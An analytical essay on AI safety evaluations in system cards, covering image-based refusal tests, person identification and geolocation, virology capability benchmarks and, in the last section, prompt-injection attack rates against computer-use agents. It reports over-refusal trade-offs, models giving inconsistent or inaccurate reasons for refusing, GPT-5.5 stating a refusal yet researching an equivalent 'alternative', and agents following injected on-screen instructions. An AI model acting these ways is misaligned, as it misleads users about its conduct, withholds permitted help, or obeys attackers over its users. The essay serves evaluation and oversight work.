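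For text, OpenAI's Astra card plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. OpenAI's launch summary, *Safety overview* (2026), calls the result a Pareto improvement, meaning the model improved on at least one measure without getting worse on the other. The summary doesn't mention the image test.

The biology results in the same card show a trade-off. "Severe" and "dual-use" requests differ in how clearly they point towards harm.

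| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Dual-use requests handled safely | Benign requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8% | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.5% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

Astra gave far fewer unsafe answers to severe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the over-refusal rate doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. SecureBio found a similar pattern when it tested the models with their safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. Many people would accept that trade-off in biology, where a single failure could be very serious, but they might not accept it for questions about family photographs.

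OpenAI warns that some of the higher jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the series, may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. OpenAI also reports a significant improvement on erotic content in Luna's image results, but Luna could have achieved this by recognising such content more accurately or by refusing more pictures of bodies. An over-refusal test with medical photographs and classical paintings would help distinguish the two, but the card's section on images reports only safety scores.

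### OpenAI's image test from 2025 to 2026

OpenAI introduced the image test with ChatGPT Agent and has reused it in the system cards for many later models. The table gives scores for five of these models. The GPT-5 Thinking scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025), which included that model for comparison. The other columns give the scores OpenAI published when it released each model.

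| Category | ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking, as reported in November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking, November 2025 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.979 | 0.984 | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| Extremism | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.980 | 1.000 | Removed |
| Attack planning | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Removed |
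| Self-harm | 0.993 | 0.976 | 0.936 | 0.999 | 0.987 |
| Erotic content | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.987 |

The test initially showed a clear difference between models. OpenAI's o3 failed on 6.9% of the hate prompts (a score of 0.931), while the later ChatGPT Agent failed on 2.1%. Since then, most scores have been so close to the maximum that the test has been more useful for detecting sudden declines than for measuring progress.

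OpenAI's image-input evaluation detected a regression on self-harm in November 2025. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.936, down from 0.976 for GPT-5 Thinking, so the failure rate rose from 2.4% to 6.4%. OpenAI reported the regression and promised further work, but released the model.

By March 2026, GPT-5.1 Thinking had a self-harm score of 0.987. OpenAI uses the latest version of each older model for comparisons, so it may have fixed the problem. But the GPT-5.4 Thinking card does not explain the change, so a reader cannot rule out a change in the test.

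Scores have also changed when the model was apparently the same. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, the version of GPT-5 dated October 3 scored 0.994 on self-harm. A month later, the comparison column for what seems to be the same version gave 0.975, which raises the failure rate from 0.6% to 2.5%. OpenAI warns in later cards that its graders and datasets change over time, so readers should compare models within one table rather than combine launch scores from several cards. The table above does combine them, so readers should not treat its small differences as a trend.

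In April 2026, OpenAI removed two categories, illicit behaviour and attack planning, saying that its disallowed-content tests already measured those harms. Removing attack planning lost little information, because GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had all scored 1.000 on it. Removing illicit behaviour matters more, because a user making an illicit request might photograph equipment or materials and ask for help. OpenAI describes the replacement tests as challenging conversations drawn from real use, but does not say how many include images.

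GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 Thinking in all four remaining categories. OpenAI called these regressions minor and not statistically significant, meaning that differences of this size could plausibly arise by chance. The claim is hard to check because the card's section on images doesn't give the number of prompts.

The self-harm scores set a lower limit on the size of the test. If each response either passes or fails, a score of 0.999 requires at least 667 graded responses, because one failure among fewer responses would give a score that rounds to 0.998 or less. With 667 responses, the fall from 0.999 to 0.987 would mean that failures rose from one to nine. If the models were equally safe, a difference that large would have about a 2% probability of arising by chance under a standard test, which is below the 5% threshold researchers commonly use for significance.

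OpenAI may still be right. It may have run each prompt several times, so the responses would not be independent, or used a stricter threshold because it was comparing several categories. One sentence would be enough to explain the method, but without that explanation an assessor should treat the decline on self-harm as an open question.

The Astra card of September 2026 has more than 80 figures but covers the image test in three sentences and a table. It reports no significant drops in performance for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI added to the card later that month.

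Astra's lower score on hate deserves attention even though OpenAI calls the drop statistically insignificant. Hate was the lowest-scoring category for ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, and the score had also fallen from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5. A series of small declines can add up even if none is significant on its own. To detect a cumulative decline, OpenAI would have to run the same version of the test on Astra and the older models.

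The card's short section on images gives no examples, no over-refusal rate and no explanation of how the images contribute to the harm. There is a reasonable case for keeping it short. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity, its highest level of concern, so the company had good reason to concentrate on that. A test that models almost always pass may also need only a brief check for regressions.

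### Google's relative scores

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports an image-to-text safety result of −0.33% compared with Gemini 3 Pro. This automated test measures violations of Google's safety policies in written answers to prompts that include images.

The minus sign appears to mean fewer violations, although Google introduces the table as showing increases or decreases in "performance", which suggests that the new model did worse. Google labels the two text safety results, +0.10% and +0.11%, "non-egregious", which makes sense only if the plus signs represent additional violations that Google reviewed and found not to be serious.

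Google also states in a footnote that a positive number means improvement for tone and following instructions, which it would not need to specify if the same rule applied to every row. Its conclusion that Gemini 3.1 Pro is safer overall than Gemini 3 Pro fits the three safety results only if a negative number means improvement there. The image result therefore almost certainly means that violations fell by 0.33 percentage points. Google prints improvements in green and regressions in red, so anyone with a colour copy can confirm the direction.

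The relative size of the improvement is unclear because it depends on how often Gemini 3 Pro broke the policy. A drop of 0.33 percentage points would remove a third of the violations if that rate was 1%, but only about 3% of them if it was 10%.

Google also reports over-refusal in the same table, which makes the trade-off easier to see than in OpenAI's image section. The result for "unjustified refusals" is −0.08%. The row's name suggests these refusals became slightly rarer, but Google describes the test as measuring the model's ability to answer borderline prompts, in which case the minus sign would mean a slight decline in that ability. The change is tiny either way. Google does not say whether the borderline prompts include images.

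Relative scores can still reveal a problem if the company explains them. In 2025, a Google spokesperson confirmed that Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than its predecessor on both text and image safety. Google acknowledged a tension between following instructions on sensitive topics and avoiding policy violations. A model that follows instructions better may also comply with more requests it should decline.

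Google DeepMind lists a card for the current-generation Gemini 4 Argon, last updated on October 13, 2026. An assessor should check whether the card gives an absolute violation rate for images, or at least names the older model used for comparison.

### Image coverage at Anthropic and xAI

Neither Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 nor xAI's card for Grok 4.20 has a separate section on refusing harmful requests with images. xAI organises its refusal tests by type of crime. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes xAI's standard test as measuring the model's willingness to help with serious crimes, such as creating or distributing child sexual abuse material. For Grok 4.20, xAI divides its main safety assessment into malicious use and loss of control. Both schemes could include requests with images, but readers could not separate the results for those requests from the rest.

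Good behaviour learned from text may not fully carry over to images, so a combined score may not be enough. OpenAI's self-harm results for GPT-5.1 Thinking illustrate the problem. Compared with GPT-5 Thinking, its score on text conversations about self-harm intent barely changed, from 0.959 to 0.958, while its score on requests for self-harm instructions fell from 0.979 to 0.950. The image score fell further, from 0.976 to 0.936. OpenAI flagged the image decline but did not list self-harm among the model's text regressions. If OpenAI had mixed the image prompts into a much larger text test, the average could easily have hidden the drop.

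## Testing what a model says about people and places in photographs

Tests built from disallowed requests are poorly suited to questions like "Who is this?", because the right response depends on who is in the picture and what the user plans to do with the answer. The question is reasonable about a portrait in a history book but alarming about a woman photographed through a café window, though neither picture is harmful.

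Four kinds of question need separate tests, since a model can handle one well and another badly.

| Question | Desired behaviour | How testers can score it | More serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is this? | Withhold a private person's name; developers disagree about celebrities | Refusal rate, plus accuracy when the model answers | Correctly naming a private stranger |
| What is this person's race or age? | Disputed: refuse, or give a hedged answer | Share of replies that follow the policy, plus accuracy for each group | Depends on the use |
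| Does this person look honest? | Draw no conclusion | Share of replies that draw none | Drawing the conclusion |
| Where was this taken? | Name a landmark, but do not lead a stranger to someone's home | Distance between the guess and the true location | A precise, correct guess about a private place |

### Names, traits and guesses

If a model correctly names a private person in a photograph, a stalker can use the name to find them, but a wrong name can also do harm. Max Woolf (minimaxir, 2025) showed six models a photograph of Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, and Mistral Small 3.2 misidentified Chan as Sheryl Sandberg, a former Meta executive. The same mistake with a picture of a crime suspect could implicate an innocent person.

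Testers also have to decide what counts as identification. A model can name a conference speaker by reading her badge, without recognising her face. If the policy allows that, refusing to read the badge is an over-refusal. But if the aim is to keep a stranger from learning her name, it makes no difference how the model found it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) draws a useful distinction between ungrounded inferences and sensitive traits, although its results concern voices rather than photographs. It defines an ungrounded inference as a conclusion that the audio alone could not support, such as how intelligent a speaker is, and a sensitive trait as one that the audio could plausibly reveal, such as an accent. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences and to hedge its answers about sensitive traits ("they sound like they have a British accent"). An early version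 of the model handled 60% of requests correctly, and the released version handled 84%.

That score combines both kinds of question, so the remaining 16% could be refusals to discuss accents, which are a nuisance, or guesses about intelligence, which are much worse. For images, the card has only a footnote stating that OpenAI evaluated text and vision and found no risks beyond those in its GPT-4 and GPT-4V cards.

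Which traits OpenAI treats as inferable also depends on the medium. It lists race among the things that cannot be determined from a voice, whereas it had treated race as a sensitive trait that GPT-4V could recognise from a face. Its policy on such traits also differed, since it had trained GPT-4V to refuse most questions about them. An assessor comparing two scores for "sensitive traits" therefore needs to check which traits each test includes and whether a hedged answer passes.

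It is harder to say which error matters more here, because a tester cannot see how people will use the answer. A slightly wrong age is harmless when a blind user asks about a family snapshot, but it could be serious if an official uses it to decide whether an asylum seeker is a child. Reporting accuracy for each group at least shows which groups would bear most of the mistakes.

When a question calls for ungrounded inference, a model that refuses usually withholds little useful information, because the picture contains no good answer. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?" as examples, and says such questions "typically" have no answer in the picture. There are exceptions, such as a woman in firefighting gear beside a fire engine, who is probably a firefighter. These matter for testing, because a model that refuses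 every question about jobs would get full marks on a test that includes only unanswerable pictures.

An inference can also be intrusive even when it is well supported. When OpenAI sampled early GPT-4V traffic, it paid particular attention to attempts to infer people's health from uploaded images. For example, a user may ask about a rash that is plainly visible in a photograph of a colleague.

### Ability and refusal

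When a model does not name the person in a photograph, it may be unable to or it may be declining to. Woolf's tests distinguish these cases. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 at first would not name Barack Obama, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did. After Woolf changed the prompt, GPT-4.1 and Claude both named Obama, as well as Chan and Zuckerberg in the correct order. Neither named Woolf from his profile picture, even with the new prompt.

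The models were therefore able to name celebrities, despite the first set of refusals. They probably could not identify Woolf, who describes himself as not notable. Four images are too few to estimate a rate. One was a film poster, and a model that recognises the film may be able to recall the cast without recognising anyone's face.

A model's explanation for a refusal is unreliable. When shown Woolf's profile picture, Mistral Small said it could not identify people in images, although it had named Obama. *Contextual Identity Laundering*, a small pilot from 2026, found that Claude Opus 4.6 attributed its refusals sometimes to policy and sometimes to a lack of ability, even within one conversation. An older version of Anthropic's developer documentation lists "people identification" as a limitation and states that Claude "cannot be used" for it, which could mean that Claude is not allowed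 to identify people or that it is unable to.

A refusal score doesn't measure what the model could do if the refusal failed. Suppose two models each refuse 95 of 100 attempts to get the name of a person in a photograph. If the first model can name 90% of the people pictured, its five failures will produce four or five correct names. If the second can name only 2%, its failures will probably produce none. A card therefore needs to report both the refusal rate and the model's ability to identify people. The ability figure also shows how much would be at risk if an update weakened the refusal training or someone found a reliable jailbreak.

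Developers can measure ability by testing a version of the model without refusal training. OpenAI does this for biology in the o3 card, using "helpful-only" models that it trained to respond even when the response is unsafe. The card's section on identifying people reports only how well the models refuse.

The ability test should also include the tools that users have. o3 can crop a picture and search the web while working on an answer, so it might find the page a photograph came from even if it cannot recognise the face. An assessor should ask whether web search was on during the test.

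### What OpenAI has stopped reporting

The o3 card of April 2025 has separate refusal scores for identification and ungrounded inference. It divides the prompts into ordinary ones and adversarial ones, meaning those written to get around the refusal.

| Test | Prompts | o1 | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying people | Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Identifying people | Adversarial | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
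| Ungrounded inference | Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Ungrounded inference | Adversarial | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

In the card, OpenAI introduces the first test as a study of the models' "ability to identify people in photos", but a score of 1 means that a model refused practically every request. A reader who skipped the surrounding text might take o3's score to mean that it had recognised everyone.

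o1, o3 and o4-mini all have the same score on ordinary identification requests, but o1 failed on 23% of the adversarial ones and o3 on 5%. o4-mini failed on 19% of the adversarial prompts for ungrounded inference, no better than the older o1. OpenAI does not explain what made these prompts adversarial, how many it used or whether the photographs showed celebrities or private people. The section also has no score for sensitive traits.

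Three months later, OpenAI introduced new image tests with ChatGPT Agent, which have no row for identification or ungrounded inference. The safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the same image tests and also omits the older ones. The contents list of the GPT-5.5 card shows no section on either subject, and the vision section of the Astra card covers only disallowed requests.

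None of these image sections explains the change. Saturation could justify dropping the ordinary identification requests, but several adversarial scores still had plenty of room to improve. Another possible reason is OpenAI's move to safe completions, because the company would have had to redesign the tests to credit a reply that describes a stranger's coat and expression without naming them. OpenAI may also still run the tests without publishing the results.

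Some related tests remain, but they are poor substitutes. The ChatGPT Agent card reports that the model correctly refused 98.5% of privacy-invasive tasks, and OpenAI's policy for that product forbids online research to infer highly private information. OpenAI's description of the test does not mention photographs. The GPT-5.5 card retains a bias test called first-person fairness. According to the o3 card, this test compares replies to users who introduce themselves with typically male or female names. That comparison does not test how a model responds to a picture of a person.

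In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic mentions an updated set of multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance. Such tests could easily include a photograph of a stranger, so an assessor should check whether they do.

### How the geolocation finding went out of date

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4V usually could not locate a photograph more precisely than the city where it was taken. Knowing only the city is little help to a stalker, so there was a fair reason to prioritize other risks at the time.

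OpenAI published the o3 card on April 16, 2025, without a geolocation test in its safety section. The next day, TechCrunch's *The latest viral ChatGPT trend is doing reverse location search from photos* (2025) reported that users had already discovered o3 could work out cities, landmarks and specific restaurants and bars from subtle clues. They uploaded menus, house fronts and selfies and told the model to imagine it was playing GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where a street scene is.

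Simon Willison (2025) describes a more careful trial by Sam Patterson, a player ranked just below the game's top division. Patterson played five rounds against o3, which made the better guess in only two but won narrowly on points because those two guesses were so close to the true locations. Patterson also planted false GPS coordinates in the image files. o3 rejected them on the grounds that they were in suburban Bangkok while the picture showed Andean coffee country. Removing location data from a photograph before posting it is therefore not enough to hide where it was taken.

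GeoGuessr results may overstate how well a model can locate ordinary photographs. The game uses Google Street View, and Willison quotes a competitive player who can recognise some countries from the camera alone. India's image quality is distinctive, and a car follows the camera in Nigeria and Tunisia. A model could have learned the same cues, which would not help it locate a holiday snapshot.

Tests on selfies address the privacy concern more directly. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that o3 located 50 highly private selfies from the internet far more accurately than non-experts did. The sample is small, and a model that can search the web may have an advantage with pictures that are already online.

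The ability to guess where a photo was taken may not have been new with o3. According to Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos*, TechCrunch found that o3 was not much better at this than GPT-4o and was sometimes wrong or unable to guess. OpenAI's outside testers had covered geolocation, among other subjects, for GPT-4o in 2024, before the company reported no added risk from vision. GPT-4o may have improved through later updates, or the testers may have seen the ability and OpenAI thought it unimportant. Without a published score, readers can't tell.

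A useful score would be based on how far each guess is from the true location, but an average can hide the privacy risk. If a model places five photographs within 50 metres and misses five others by 2,000 kilometres, its average error is about 1,000 kilometres. That sounds harmless, but the model has found five people's streets. The share of guesses within a short distance, such as 100 metres, is a better measure of the risk. A card should also report how often the model declines to guess, for the same reason that it should report both ability and refusal for faces.

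OpenAI does not appear to have retested geolocation in its later cards. The image tests for GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Astra do not include it, so a reader of the company's cards could assume the 2023 finding still holds.

Academic researchers have continued to study geolocation. *Where on Earth?* (2025) is a benchmark for geolocation at different scales, and *GeoRC* (2026) examines the chain of reasoning behind a guess. Other researchers are developing defences. *GeoCloak* (2026) alters peripheral clues in a picture while trying to preserve its meaning, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses image generation to reduce what a photograph reveals. These defences could help people who edit their own pictures before posting them, but not someone who appears in a picture that a stranger took.

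### The dispute over describing people

The reasons for restricting descriptions are privacy and bias. If anyone with a phone can put a name to a face, people can no longer walk down a street anonymously. Woolf, who dislikes the present refusals, accepts that looser rules and better models could eventually expose people who are not public figures. He also sees no clear way to decide who counts as notable. Describing people's traits also has risks. In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI lists surveillance and unequal quality of service among the possible harms of identifying traits from a voice, and both apply to faces too.

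But some people need these descriptions. Blind testers of Be My AI wanted to know about the faces that sighted people can see. Woolf ran into the refusals while building a tool to sort and search images, and he argues that privacy rules hardly apply to public figures. Historians labelling a photo archive would have the same problem. A researcher checking whether newspapers show fewer older women than older men needs a model that will estimate age and gender, so a blanket refusal meant to prevent bias can also make bias harder to study.

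The two sides conflict less over describing a person's appearance than over naming them. A sighted bus passenger can see a stranger's expression and approximate age, but not their name. A hedged description gives a blind passenger roughly the same information without making the stranger easier to trace. The case for allowing such descriptions is strong, provided the model describes all groups about equally well. Refusing to describe anyone would leave any accuracy gap between groups uncorrected and make it harder for outsiders to find.

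Deciding whether a model should name people for blind users is harder, because sighted people can recognise their friends and the prime minister. A developer could permit names for public figures, but would then have to decide who counts as one. A user could supply labelled photographs of friends for the model to match, but the same feature would let someone search a crowd for a former partner.

Developers have different policies on whether a model may name celebrities in photographs. In July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash named celebrities that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 initially declined to name. A high refusal rate on celebrity photographs would be a success under a policy that forbids naming them but over-refusal under one that allows it, so an assessor cannot compare these scores between companies unless each card states whom its model is allowed to name.

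## Testing dangerous capabilities that depend on images

A capability test measures what a model can do for someone who gets past its refusals. The tester sets questions or tasks, marks the answers and compares the score with a level the developer has linked to serious harm. A high score on a test of weapons knowledge is a reason for stricter safeguards, unlike a high score on a refusal test, which is reassuring.

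The levels come from the developer's safety framework. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known kind of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon.

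### Why testers remove the refusals

Refusals can hide what a model knows about biology, just as they can hide its ability to recognise faces. In SecureBio's text-only test on dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. If SecureBio had counted refusals as wrong answers, Opus 4 would have scored below 10% and looked far less capable than it was.

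Leaving out the refused questions only partly solves the problem, because the remaining ones may be easier. A response that states a refusal can also still contain useful help. In another of SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every attempt at a planning task, then often researched an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements.

Anthropic therefore runs much of its biology testing on a helpful-only version of the model, as OpenAI did for o3. For Claude Mythos 5.1, the helpful-only version was earlier than the released model and still refused occasionally. Several scores in the card come from that earlier version, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether the virology score is one of them.

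### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures practical knowledge of laboratory work with viruses, such as how to isolate viruses, grow cells and work out why an experiment has failed. SecureBio developed it with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. SecureBio chose methods that could be used for both medicine and weapons, and left out openly hazardous material. A question might include a photograph of a dish of cells, and the model has to pick which of several explanations fit the image. Some questions test tacit knowledge, which people tend to learn by doing lab work rather than by reading papers.

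SecureBio counts 322 questions in its virology test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of 279, of which 172 require images, so a text-only run would leave out about 60% of them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared developers' 2025 cards and reported that xAI gave Grok 4 only the text questions. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with single-choice virology questions from SecureBio, a format in which lucky guesses are more common. None of these scores is directly comparable with a result on the full test.

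Experts averaged 22.1% on the full test and 21.1% on the text-only part. These scores are low partly because test takers must select every correct answer in SecureBio's multiple-response tests. If a question has five options, there are 31 possible selections, and a random guess would succeed about 3% of the time. SecureBio also notes that experts often answer only some of a test's questions, so the human average and a model's score may not be based on the same questions.

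Virologists get most of these questions wrong but still do successful laboratory work. A high score therefore shows unusually broad knowledge of the field, but that knowledge isn't necessary for the work and may not be enough for someone with no laboratory experience.

### Whether images change the risk

In 2023, OpenAI reused GPT-4's assessment of weapons risks for GPT-4V, on the grounds that image input did not meaningfully change those risks. By August 2025, it was testing GPT-5 on multimodal virology questions from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. The company had good reason to change its approach, because if most questions in an expert-written test of virology troubleshooting need a picture, a text-only assessment misses much of what a laboratory worker might ask.

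The models had also improved since GPT-4V misread scientific figures. In April 2026, SecureBio's biologists showed GPT-5.5 two figures from an unpublished study, so it could not have recalled the answer from a published paper. It interpreted the figures and judged their significance correctly.

None of this proves that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-4V. To test its claim, a developer would have to give one model the same problems twice, once with photographs and once with written descriptions. Equal scores would suggest that images add little for a user who can describe what is on the lab bench. Novices often can't, because they may not know which features of a cell culture matter. They can still photograph it, so image input may help them more than this experiment would show.

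### Scores and thresholds

Anthropic considers a VCT score notable if it is at least the expert average of 22.1%. The table gives recent scores from Anthropic's system cards. The first two come from hugobowne's summary of the April 2026 card. Anthropic has since updated its version of the test to support newer models' thinking and effort settings.

| Model | Score before the update | Score after the update |
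|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not given | 58% |

The update reversed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5. This supports Anthropic's view that the differences are not meaningful. A gap of three or four points on this test is weak evidence of which model is more dangerous. The evidence that models outscore human experts is much stronger. In SecureBio's own run, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore them all.

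Every model in the table scored more than twice the notable level, so that level no longer distinguishes between them. A low score would have been some reassurance, because a model that had less knowledge than the average expert would probably give poor laboratory advice. A high score removes that reassurance but doesn't prove that a beginner could build a weapon with the model's help.

Anthropic handles this uncertainty by assuming the worse case. In May 2025, it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the kind of help its framework then placed at AI Safety Level 3, so it released the model with that level's safeguards. It now treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it says it is hard to be fully confident either way. The protections include classifiers that check exchanges in real time, limits on who can get exemptions, and security against theft of the model. Once a developer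 makes this assumption, the VCT score matters less than how well the protections work.

For CB-2, by contrast, Anthropic concludes that the model falls short of the threshold. Its automated tests for this level use genetic sequences and viral shells, not laboratory images. It also asked experts to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic cites the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch.

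Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the next model, released in November, also fell short of CB-2, but complained that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have changed the verdict. The complaint is fair, since readers can't check a decision against a threshold that the developer has not set. But a fixed threshold has problems too. Models scored far above the expert average on the VCT, and Anthropic is still unsure whether they have the capability that beating it was supposed to indicate.

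### What a high score shows about practical help

By mid-2025, leading models were outperforming experts on several written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. The researchers chose the models partly for their VCT results and used them without safety classifiers.

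The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily arise by chance.

The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and its members generally got further through the steps even when they did not finish. The best estimate from the pooled data was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

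The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, a task in which people have to judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. About 60% of the AI group uploaded images at some point, but those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed. This is weak evidence about the value of images, because the researchers did not assign uploads at random, and people may have uploaded more photographs when their cells were dying.

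Hong and colleagues suggest that a test such as the VCT might overstate the help a novice gets because experts wrote its questions, in technical language and with the relevant details already selected. A novice has to notice that something is wrong, photograph the right thing, ask a useful question and recognise a bad answer. Anthropic's testers similarly found that Mythos 5.1 users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, possibly because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words.

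The trial is also a limited guide to the present. Participants used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added partway through, and current models are much stronger. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. A later virology trial in Anthropic's April 2026 card found larger effects. According to hugobowne's summary, mean scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview as an agent. Those assisted by Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6. The summary does not mention any laboratory work, so these scores may reflect better plans rather than better laboratory results.

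### Testing an image generator with written questions

The VCT gives a model pictures and asks for an answer in text. OpenAI had to do the reverse for its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers two image generators, Sunburst and Flare. To test for dangerous capabilities, it took biology and cybersecurity questions designed for language models and told the generator to draw its reasoning and final answer as a picture. OpenAI graded only the final answer, by the same criteria it uses for text.

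OpenAI reports that neither model reached its High threshold in either field, but it publishes no scores. A reader can't tell whether the models came close or failed almost every question.

To answer a question correctly in this test, the generator must have the relevant knowledge, work through the problem on the canvas and draw the words legibly. A low score does not show which step failed, but it is still good evidence about one kind of misuse. Someone who asks the generator a question of this type and gets unreadable text cannot use any knowledge the generator has.

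A low score is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is absent. OpenAI advertises better infographics and layout in this release, so the drawing problem is shrinking, and a later version could score much higher without knowing any more biology. Grading only the final answer could also miss a useful step in the drawn reasoning when the conclusion is wrong. However, OpenAI's choice has the practical advantage that it can grade the images by the same rules as its language models' answers.

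The method can't rule out harm that depends on the picture itself. Questions written for language models have answers in words, but people use image generators for things like labelled diagrams and edited photographs. A generator could fail a written question about a piece of equipment and still draw it well enough to help someone assemble it. The generator also needs little knowledge of its own if the user or another AI model supplies the content. To cover these uses, OpenAI would need tasks in which experts judge whether the images are accurate and useful.

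Refusals may have affected the result too. In the finished product, a language model screens requests before they reach the generator. OpenAI does not say whether it turned this screening off for the test. If the screening stayed on, some of the low scores could be due to blocked requests.

For biology, OpenAI supplements the test with the safeguards it would use for a model with High biological capability, including a monitor that checks input and output images. It describes no similar precaution for cybersecurity, so the unpublished cybersecurity scores matter more. For its third category of severe risk, AI self-improvement, OpenAI argues that image models can't create and run code in the way self-improvement would require.

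### Malicious instructions on a screen

Some models can operate a computer by looking at a screenshot, deciding where to click or what to type, and then repeating this with a new screenshot. Anyone who can put text on the screen, for example by sending an email, can try to give the model instructions, an attack called prompt injection. Vulnerability to this attack is not itself a dangerous capability, but it comes with the ability to read images.

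To measure resistance to malicious instructions, testers place them in simulated tasks and count how often the model follows them. The rates used to be high. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of the attacks worked.

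If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 30 attempts. The rate of at least one success was still only 78.6% after 200 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to exploit than others. Because an average success rate doesn't show that difference, a card should also report how many scenarios had at least one success.

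Anthropic reports both figures in two of its three tests of this kind for Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1. The security company Gray Swan built the first test from attacks people devised in public competitions. In the second, an automated attacker improves its attacks by practising on the test scenarios.

| Test | Attempts allowed per scenario | Successful attacks without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
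|---|---|---|---|
| Competition attacks, computer-use scenarios | 15 | 4.1% chance that at least one attempt succeeds | Not reported |
| Automated attacker, computer use | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Attacks on a model using a web browser | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 of 110 scenarios | None |

The results in the second row can look like near-immunity or a serious weakness, depending on which figure a developer quotes. The attacker succeeded in only two of 2,800 attempts, but those successes affected one scenario in seven. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. However, an attacker can send one email to thousands of people.

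The scores reflect both Fable 5.1 and older Claude models, which answer the requests that Fable 5.1's classifiers block. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks occurred in attempts where an older model had answered a blocked request. Including the older models makes the test closer to what users experience, but less informative about Fable 5.1 itself.

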